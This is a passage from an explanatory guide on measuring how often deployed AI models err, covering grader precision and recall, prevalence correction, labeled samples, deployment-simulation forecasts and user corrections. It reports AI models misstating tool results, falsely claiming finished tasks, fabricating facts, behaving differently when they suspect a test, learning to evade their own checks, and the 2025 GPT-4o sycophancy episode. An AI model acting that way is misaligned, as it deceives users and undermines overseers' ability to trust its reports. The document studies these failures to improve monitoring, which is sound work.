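| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 33.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 55% | 100% | 99% | 5% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 28% | 97.8% | 87% | 16.5% |

These aren't estimates of how often deployed assistants fail, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search that favored cases likely to make models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. The grader also makes mistakes. When checked against a human reviewer on about 50 answers of each kind, it had 68% precision and 85% recall for irrelevant use, and 83% precision and 81% recall for reinforced beliefs. All the models in the table have successors.

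The paper's control tests show more about the role of memory. When five models answered the belief questions without any memories, they still failed about 30% of the time. Some of these failures were ordinary agreeableness, and the grader, which could see the user's beliefs, may also have penalized answers that agreed with them by chance. In another test, the researchers replaced the memories in 50 cases with ones from other cases. The models' failure rates on beliefs fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, so the particular memories caused most of the failures.

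A live check can use the same comparison. A grader first looks for answers that use a memory the request didn't need, and the operator regenerates those answers without the memory. If the new reply is just as helpful and no longer mentions Dana's diet, the memory shouldn't have been included. Useful personalization is the most likely false alarm, since a vegan asking for dinner ideas wants the assistant to remember their diet.

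Loading fewer memories reduces these failures, but it can make models miss helpful memories far more often. When Pulipaka and colleagues loaded only memories that were at least 60% similar to the request, irrelevant use of memories fell from 50% to zero, and reinforcement of beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories was a better compromise. Irrelevant use fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%, though the models reinforced beliefs almost as often as before. An operator that tightens retrieval after complaints about intrusive answers should therefore also test whether the assistant still accounts for a stored allergy when the user asks for a recipe.

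## Measuring how good a check is and how often the assistant errs

Before relying on any of these checks, an operator needs to know how often the check's flags are right (precision) and what share of errors it catches (recall). Published scores can't tell the operator either, because precision depends on how common errors are in the operator's own traffic, and recall depends on which errors its assistant makes. People therefore have to label some real answers so that the operator can compare their labels with the check's results.

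### Labeling a sample of real answers

1. Write down what counts as an error and which reference decides it. For the kitchen shop, this could be the returns page, the tool log, the customer's earlier messages and the current price list.
2. Draw answers at random from all traffic, including answers that the check passed.
3. Have at least two people label each answer separately, using the same references and without seeing the check's verdict, which could sway them.
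4. Measure how well they agree, then settle the disagreements.
5. Compare the final labels with the verdicts, and compute precision and recall for each type of error.
6. Repeat with new answers whenever the assistant's model, its prompt or the grader changes.

User-reported conversations can't replace the random sample. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), error rates on these conversations should be much higher than the true rates in production.

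Simple agreement between labelers can be misleading when errors are rare. If two people each mark 2% of answers as faulty at random, they will agree on 96% of the answers. Researchers often report kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Labelers who answered at random would have an expected kappa of 0, and labelers who always agreed would have a kappa of 1. A low kappa often means the definition of an error is unclear, and rewriting the definition may help more than adding labelers.

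Labeling mistakes also matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers contain an error, and the labelers wrongly mark 1% of the correct answers as faulty. That adds 98 false errors to the 200 real ones, so a perfect check would appear to miss about a third of all errors.

A random sample may also contain too few errors to measure recall. At a 2% error rate, 800 answers include about 16 errors, of which only two or three may be memory failures. If the check catches 10 of the 16, its true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. To include more errors, the operator can add answers from riskier groups, as long as it applies the sampling weights described earlier.

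### AuthenHallu, a test on real conversations

Many benchmarks for hallucination checks contain errors that researchers told a model to make, or answers to questions written for research. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labeled conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, has 400 conversations with two question-answer pairs each, for a total of 800 pairs.

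Three people independently labeled the first 200 conversations, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.591). Given how common errors were, this implies that they agreed on about 82% of answers. One person labeled the other 200 conversations alone. Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination. The rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates and times.

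The 31.4% isn't an estimate for all chats in 2023 or for current assistants. The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, removed topics that were mostly stories or code, and chose the conversations closest to the center of each remaining topic. They also defined errors broadly, and 85 of the 251 errors are conflicts with the user's request. One such reply describes amphetamine to a user who asked how to make it, which doesn't answer the question but needn't contain anything false. Only nine errors contradict the earlier conversation, so the benchmark provides little evidence about memory failures.

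Ren and colleagues then asked six open models, released in 2024 and 2025, whether each answer contained a hallucination. The models had no access to documents or the web. The false alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7% | 28% |
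| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 8% |
| Majority of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 | 60.0% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 20% |

The human labelers averaged an F1 of 73.8% when the researchers scored them against each other in the same way. The best grader was therefore about ten points below the human average, which is a fairer comparison than its distance from 100%. Showing the graders the first exchange before they judged the second raised Qwen-3-32B's F1 slightly, to 64.3%, and lowered the F1 of every other grader.

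A current model would probably do better, especially with sources to check against. But people agreed with OpenAI's grader on only 75% of claims in 2025, even though it could browse the web.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Qwen-3-32B caught 162 of the 251 errors. Since 63.3% of its flags were correct, it must have flagged about 256 answers, including 94 of the 549 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 17.1%.

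Now suppose an operator uses the same grader on 10,000 answers, of which 2% contain an error.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an error | 200 | 129 |
| Sound | 9,800 | 1,678 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,807 |

Only 129 of the 1,807 flags are right, so precision falls from 63% to about 7%, even though the grader hasn't changed. For half of its flags to be right at this error rate, the grader would need a false alarm rate of about 1.3%. The flags still help a reviewer, who would find one error in every 14 flagged answers, compared with one in 50 answers chosen at random.

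When a behavior is very rare, every flag for it may be a false positive. An OpenAI monitor rates misbehavior by the company's coding agents from 0 to 4, where 4 means an action is part of a broader plan against the user's or company's wishes. As of September 2026, the monitor had given a 4 only in false positives or artificial tests.

### From the flag rate to the error rate

An operator that reported the share of flagged answers as its error rate would announce 18% when the truth was 2%. The flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

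flag rate = recall × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate).

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

In the example, this is (0.1807 − 0.1712) / (0.6454 − 0.1712), or 2%. The formula dates from 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent version for LLM graders.

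The estimate is only as accurate as the rates used to calculate it. If the false alarm rate is actually 16%, the same 1,807 flags imply an error rate of 4.3%, but if it is 18%, they imply an error rate below 0.2%. The formula can also give a negative number, which may mean that the false alarm rate is lower on live traffic than in the test.

Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty. Let *p* be the flag rate among *n* graded answers, *r* the recall measured on *mₑ* labeled errors, *f* the false alarm rate measured on *mₛ* labeled sound answers, and *b* the estimated error rate. Then

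variance of *b* ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *b*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*mₑ* + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*mₛ*] / (*r* − *f*)².

With AuthenHallu's 251 errors and 549 sound answers, the 2% estimate has a 95% interval from 0% to about 9%. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, so grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval. Labeling more sound answers would narrow it much more. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how many answers of each kind to label.

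*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the flag rate and subtracts the average amount by which the check overestimated the error rate in the labeled sample. A tuned version gives the check less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Suppose the operator has labels for 800 random answers from its own traffic, plus verdicts from a grader like Qwen-3-32B on 10,000 others. The paper's formulas then give these margins around an error rate of 2%.

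| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.8 points |
| Tuned version | ±0.96 points |
| The 800 human labels alone | ±0.97 points |

At this error rate, the grader adds almost nothing to the estimate, and two of the methods make it worse. The operator should just report the share of errors that people found. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would be more useful. The tuned version's margin would then be about ±0.66 points, which would otherwise take about 1,700 human labels.

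Lee and colleagues defend the correction formula because it still works when the labeled answers come from a different mix of traffic. For example, Qwen-3-32B flagged 256 answers in AuthenHallu, where 251 answers contained an error, so it seems to overestimate the error rate by only 0.6 points. If other traffic had a flag rate of 18.1% and a true error rate of 2%, subtracting that overestimate would give an error rate of 17.4%. The correction formula would give 2%, but only if recall and the false alarm rate are the same in both sets of answers, which is often doubtful. Labeling a random sample of recent traffic avoids the problem.

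### Blind spots that graders share

Ren and colleagues tested three majority votes among graders, and none had a higher F1 than Qwen-3-32B alone. If Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1 had made their mistakes independently, their majority would have caught about 68% of errors and wrongly flagged about 12% of sound answers, for an F1 of about 70%. The actual majority caught 66% of errors but wrongly flagged 20% of sound answers, which is 110 false alarms instead of about 63.

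Ren and colleagues conclude that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the shared false alarms may also be real errors that the labelers missed, particularly in the half that one person labeled alone. An operator can check this by having a second person review the answers that all graders flagged but the labeler passed.

A grader can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. If both learned from web pages that give American mains voltage as 230 volts, the assistant will tell Dana that her kettle will work in Chicago, and the grader will agree. AuthenHallu doesn't measure this risk well because its graders are newer than the models that wrote the answers. When the same model writes and grades the answers, its recall as a grader may be lower than the benchmark suggests.

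The operator should therefore measure recall on errors its current assistant made, and report separately how often the grader catches errors the assistant repeats every time. A grader from another company may help, but it may have been trained on many of the same pages. Checks that use a reference or the tool log are less likely to fail on the same answers.

### When the measurements go out of date

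Recall and the false alarm rate describe one grader, one assistant and one period. Any of the following can change them.

- The company that hosts the grader updates its model.
- The assistant gets a new model and makes subtler errors.
- Customers start asking about a new product.
- The shop rewrites its returns page, and the grader misreads the new layout.

A fixed set of labeled answers helps separate a change in the grader from the other causes. The operator reruns the grader on this set every week, using the stored sources, and if the verdicts change, the grader has changed. If the verdicts stay the same while the live flag rate rises from 18.1% to 19%, the assistant's error rate may have doubled to about 4%, or new kinds of questions may have raised the false alarm rate by about one percentage point. The operator needs labels for recent answers to tell which happened.

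Error rates also change without a new model release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations each week. Rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from that model to the next, although very large changes were more common between models. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. An operator that compares the week before a release with the week after could easily credit or blame the new model for an ordinary fluctuation.

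Results also can't be compared with earlier ones after the grader changes, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes for its disallowed content scores. An operator that replaces its grader can run the old and new ones on the same answers for a few weeks to see how much of any jump in scores comes from the grader.

### Training a model against its own check

A company may want to use a check's verdicts to train the assistant, for example by rewarding answers that pass. The assistant can then improve its score on the check either by making fewer errors or by making errors that the check misses.

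Suppose training corrects all 129 errors that the grader catches in the earlier 10,000 answers, but none of the 71 that it misses. The assistant's error rate falls from 2% to 0.7%, but the grader's recall falls to 0% because it misses every remaining error. The flag rate falls to 17.0%. The correction formula, still using the old recall, estimates an error rate slightly below zero, so the operator would conclude that the assistant no longer makes mistakes.

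Training could also make the assistant worse. If the grader tends to flag correct answers that contain exact figures, the assistant may learn to leave out prices and dates. The grader would then raise fewer false alarms, but the answers would be less useful.

Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against a list of criteria, just because they have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On the professional version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, without telling the models about the penalty.

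Choosing among prompts has the same effect, but weaker. If the shop tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it may have chosen a prompt whose errors the grader tends to miss. The safest approach is to keep one check and a set of human labels out of both training and prompt selection. If the error rate falls when measured by the training check but not when measured by the separate labels, the assistant has probably learned to satisfy the check.

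### Replaying conversations with a new model

All of these measurements need answers from the assistant, but before customers use a new model, an operator would like to know how often it will err. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI estimates this with a method called deployment simulation.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
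2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the graders' instructions and count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

They measure the accuracy of a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller:

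error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, based on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. For example, a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by that factor if the actual rate is 15. The paper also reports that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Some of the rates for GPT-5.4 are below, in flags per 100,000 replies.

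| Behavior | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

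The method correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Across all 20 behaviors, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 cases, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate in 8. Operators most need to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell in advance which behaviors will have them.

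OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. The rate of fabricated facts therefore isn't a hallucination rate. If a model mistakenly gives American mains voltage as 230 volts, with no sign in its reasoning that the figure is wrong, the error isn't counted. Williams and colleagues note that graders that rely on this reasoning could miss more cases if future models' reasoning becomes less legible. The measured rate would then fall even if the models fabricated just as much.

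OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, but gives no figure. Since the same grader produces both the forecast and the actual rate, a forecast can correctly predict the number of flags even if both numbers misstate how many fabrications there are. If half the flags for GPT-5.4 were false, only 161 of the 322 flags per 100,000 replies would be real fabrications, not counting any the grader missed.

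The GPT-5.6 card reports another median error of 1.5 for misbehavior of this kind, but this one tests how realistic the replay is, not the forecasts. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the result with what had really happened. The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software since making them.

Unrealistic replays caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Tools are especially hard to replay because live ones could repeat real actions. For coding agents, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. A shop would also need to restore the memory store to its state on the day of the original conversation,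 or the new model might receive a Bristol address that Dana hadn't mentioned yet.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At such low rates, false alarms could make up much of both counts. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. It may therefore have behaved more carefully than it would in real use.

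The method also needs many conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If an error occurs once in 10,000 replies, a shop that replays 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

Even a large improvement can be hard to detect with a weak grader. If a new model cut the shop's error rate from 2% to 1%, a grader like Qwen-3-32B would flag only about half a percentage point fewer answers. With separate samples of 10,000 answers from each model, chance could easily produce a difference twice that size. Replaying the same conversations with both models reduces some of this noise. Reviewers can then label both answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them.

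## What user corrections, complaints and takeovers reveal

A human intervention signal is anything a person does that suggests the assistant went wrong, such as correcting it, complaining or taking over the task. For example, if the assistant sends a courier to the wrong city, the user can report the error before any automated check finds it. These signals can supply facts that no log contains. But people also correct and complain for reasons unrelated to errors, and many errors produce no signal.

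### Types of signal

The signals below run roughly from the least effort for the person to the most.

| Signal | Who gives it, and at what cost | Error it may indicate | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The user, with one click | Any error the user noticed | A slow reply, or a correct but unwelcome answer |
| Rephrased or repeated request | The user, with another message | A misread question or a forgotten instruction | The first request was vague |
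| Explicit correction | The user, who has to know or suspect the right answer | A false claim or an outdated memory | The user is mistaken or has had a change of mind |
| Edit to an answer | The user, with minutes of work | A wrong figure or an unsupported sentence | Style |
| Edit to a saved memory | The user, who has to find the memory page | An invented or outdated memory | Privacy, or a fact that changed today |
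| Interruption | Someone who is watching the agent work | A wrong action in progress | The agent is slow, or the user has seen enough |
| Escalation to staff | The user, who may have to wait in a queue | Repeated errors, or a courier that never came | Some requests need a person anyway |
| Full takeover | The user or an employee, who does the remaining work | A stuck agent, or a false report of success | The person always meant to finish the task |

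Few people will wait in a queue over a trivial mistake, so signals that take users more effort probably reflect more serious problems on average. They are also rarer, and they still have mixed causes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. The 32% includes cases where the user supplied context that the agent never had, so it isn't a count of errors.

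### Finding corrections in ordinary messages

Ratings and takeovers usually leave their own log entries, but corrections and rephrased requests are ordinary messages that software has to pick out. Searching for the word "wrong" would flag the question "What's wrong with my kettle?" and miss the correction "It's Bristol". Operators therefore use a trained classifier or an LLM grader, which reads each user message and the conversation before it, then assigns a label from a list.

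*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instructs a grader to look for "pushback", meaning that the user corrects the agent, interrupts it, or changes the approach because of what it did. The grader doesn't count next steps, answers to the agent's questions, requests for information, or facts the agent couldn't have had. It must judge from the message and the agent's previous actions, not from tone alone, and write one sentence saying which part of the message conflicts with which part of the agent's work.

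Suppose Dana asks for a courier on Thursday, and the assistant confirms a collection from Leeds on Thursday. She then sends three messages.

| Dana's message | What the grader needs to know | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you make it Bristol?" | She told the shop in the spring that she had moved there | Correction |
| "Can you make it Friday?" | She asked for Thursday and got Thursday | Changed wish |
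| "Can you tell me what time?" | She hadn't asked about the time before | Follow-up question |

The messages have almost the same wording. The second would be a correction if Dana had originally asked for Friday, and the first would be new information if she had never mentioned her move. A grader that receives only today's conversation will label the first message as new information even though she mentioned the move before, and the operator would then miss a memory failure.

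Definitions also differ between studies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a request for information missing from the previous answer as negative feedback, so it might include Dana's question about the time, which the *SWE-WhatIf* instructions would normally leave out. Rates of "negative feedback" and "pushback" therefore can't be compared directly.

Users' corrections can be wrong, so the operator should check them before counting an error. For example, a user might tell the assistant that the American household voltage is 230 volts when the assistant had correctly said 120.

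### Feedback in 109 conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models, and 34 came from WildChat, where people got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers sorted feedback into praise and four negative types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for something the answer had left out. Two of the researchers separately labeled about half the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its type.

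Feedback was very common, and almost all of it was negative. These are the researchers' counts of messages that contained feedback, after they dropped one faulty LMSYS conversation.

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

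These rates are probably higher than in ordinary traffic. An earlier study had picked the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback. Long conversations are also more likely to contain problems, since a user who gets a good first answer may leave.

GPT-4o-mini detected this feedback poorly, with 36% recall and 61% precision. Given the counts above, flagging messages at random would give about 83% precision, so the 61% figure is hard to explain unless the paper calculated it differently. On an easier set, precision was 100%, but every message in that set contained feedback, so false alarms were impossible. A current model would probably do better, but an operator should still test its own classifier on complete conversations.

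The researchers also tested whether feedback can improve a model. They took conversations with negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write better replies from either the original request alone or the request plus the user's feedback. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new replies. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests.

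| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | With feedback | WildBench, request only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the detailed ones. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. A complaint often describes what one user wanted, so the original answer may still be right for other people.

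Praise was an even less reliable guide. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

### How often people step in

Published rates for deployed agents come mostly from coding.

| Source | Who | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code users with about 10 sessions | Interrupt 5% of turns |
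| Anthropic | More experienced users | Interrupt about 9% of turns |
| Anthropic | Its own staff, August to December 2025 | Interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session |
| *SWE-chat* | Open-source developers | Interrupt 4.5% of turns and push back on 45.7% |

The last row comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. An LLM grader labeled a message as pushback if it corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users interrupted or pushed back on half of all turns, yet the grader gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Most pushback must therefore have occurred in sessions that went reasonably well. An operator that counted each instance of pushback as a failed task would greatly overstate the failure rate.

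Takeovers are harder to count because people often finish the work outside the assistant. In coding, the final files give some indication. Baumann and colleagues compared what the agents wrote with what developers saved to their projects, and found that 59.4% of the agents' code survived. Developers deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it. A shop could similarly compare the assistant's draft emails with the ones its staff send.

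### When people think an agent needs interrupting

When a user interrupts an assistant, the error may not have occurred just before the interruption. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested how well people agree on when to intervene. Three trained annotators read the same 56 actions by a coding agent fixing a bug and marked where it should pause, reflect or clarify something.

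The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.047. The pair that agreed most had a kappa of 0.35, while another pair agreed less often than expected by chance. One annotator had first flagged 53 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

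Three people and one run are too few to show how much annotators disagree in general, but the result is still a reason not to train a monitor to copy one person's interruptions. LLM graders were also inconsistent. With the same settings, Claude flagged 6 actions for reflection in one test and 13 in another.

Modgil notes that the annotators and the automated methods tended to pick the same general part of the run, roughly actions 29 to 50. After an interruption, a reviewer should therefore check a long stretch of the log, not just the last action, because the mistake may have happened much earlier, when nobody was watching.

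### PULSE and the missing ratings

Most users never rate anything. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, propose PULSE, a method for estimating the ratings users didn't give. They tested it on OpenHands, a coding agent, with 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions.

1. Whenever the agent finishes a piece of work, the software asks the user for one to five stars. Users rated about 5% of interactions, which gave 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07.
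2. A model learns to predict the rating from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages, signs that the agent misunderstood, and whether the session ended with the code being uploaded.
3. The model predicts a rating for every session, and a formula combines the predictions with the real ratings.

This is the tuned version of prediction-powered inference from the previous section, with ratings in place of error labels:

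estimated satisfaction = *R* + *λ*(*U* − *P*),

where *R* is the average real rating, *U* is the average prediction for unrated sessions, *P* is the average prediction for rated ones and *λ* is the weight given to the predictions. If *R* is 4.1, *U* is 4.0, *P* is 4.2 and *λ* is 0.5, the estimate is 4.0. The correction lowers the average because the unrated sessions look slightly worse.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that PULSE narrowed the uncertainty in comparisons between agent designs by almost 40%. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of only 0.29 between the model's predicted ratings and the real ones. With many more unrated sessions than rated ones, the width of the uncertainty interval should be multiplied by about √(1 − correlation²), which is a reduction of about 4% here. A 40% reduction would take a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the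 model trained on some of the ratings used in the comparisons, which would make the intervals too narrow. An operator that copies the method should have the model predict only ratings it wasn't trained on.

The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. In this case, users who gave ratings sent more messages, but the other features differed little. That is reassuring, but the sessions could still differ in ways the features can't capture. For example, if users who silently lose faith in the agent never rate it, the formula can't correct for their absence.

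Even a perfect estimate of user satisfaction would not measure whether the assistant's answers were true. Interaction quality can also be hard to judge. *How People Use ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Thoughtful Technologist, reports that people who rated it for a large study of ChatGPT use agreed little with one another, with a kappa of 0.13.

### Errors that nobody reports

Users correct an error only if they notice it and bother to respond. If they notice 40% of errors and report a quarter of those, corrections have a recall of 10%. The share they notice depends heavily on the type of error. Unlike the Leeds address, the wrong American voltage may go unnoticed until Dana's sister plugs in the kettle. Dana may then phone the shop instead of returning to the chat, and her complaint will count against the assistant only if staff link it to the original conversation.

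Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users give no sign that an assistant has failed, using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Language models flagged some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. In one type of failure, called the confidence trap, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

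The 79% figure for invisible failures needs careful reading because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and had no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The two models that labeled failures agreed 94% of the time when they worked from the same summary of warning signs, but agreement was 86% when they read the conversations themselves.

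Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the requests. Failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. This invisibility was almost inevitable, because they used only single-message conversations and no user reacted to the new answers.

What users report varies with their experience. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skillfully the person used the assistant.

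| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Conversations with a visible failure | 38% | 3% |

The last row multiplies the other two. An operator who counted only visible failures would think that skilled users had 13 times as many problems, when they had fewer than three times as many. Skilled users also brought harder tasks, which explains some of the difference. Part of the pattern follows from the definitions, because the model that rated skill gave credit for questioning and refining answers, which also makes failures visible.

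An operator that fixes only what users complain about will mostly fix the problems of its most demanding users. Beginners may be getting wrong answers about returns and refunds without complaining.

### When users approve of worse answers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

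User feedback was one cause of the sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes combined to produce the problem, and that ChatGPT's memory made it worse.

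User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the model. The company ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their reactions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but positive reactions in the A/B tests persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. Both the training and the A/B tests rewarded answers that people liked at the time, so the tests were poorly suited to revealing that people liked the wrong things. None of OpenAI's other evaluations tested for sycophancy.

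The same can happen with facts. If Dana writes that she is sure her kettle will work in Chicago, she will probably rate an assistant that agrees higher than one that explains the voltage problem. She will have given that rating before the kettle fails. An operator could reduce this problem by asking for a second rating later, once the refund has arrived or the customer has used the product.

### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

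If corrections to the shop's assistant fall by half, the assistant may be making half as many errors. Leaving aside corrections with other causes, the same fall could also occur because users notice half as large a share of the errors, or report half as large a share of those they notice.

| | Error rate | Errors noticed | Noticed errors reported | Corrections per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
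| Before | 4% | 50% | 30% | 60 |
| Better answers | 2% | 50% | 30% | 30 |
| Greater trust | 4% | 25% | 30% | 30 |
| Users giving up | 4% | 50% | 15% | 30 |

In published data, Anthropic staff intervened less often during the months when the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like real improvement, although Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded.

In Baumann and colleagues' data, developers accepted 65% of what the agent produced when it wrote practically all the code they kept, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But the code from the first group introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line. Trust, or at least less scrutiny, may explain this pattern. Habit can also reduce scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests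 but reject 39% of its plans, and suggests that many click through the requests without reading them.

In one PULSE comparison, users sent 32% fewer messages when OpenHands ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Their satisfaction was also almost 8% lower with GPT-5, and they uploaded code less often, so the most likely explanation is that users gave up, rather than that GPT-5 needed less correcting.

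To separate these explanations, the shop should have people label a random sample of answers from before and after the fall. If the error rate is unchanged, the assistant hasn't improved. The shop can then check whether customers still finish their returns, whether they come back, and whether more of them now phone instead.

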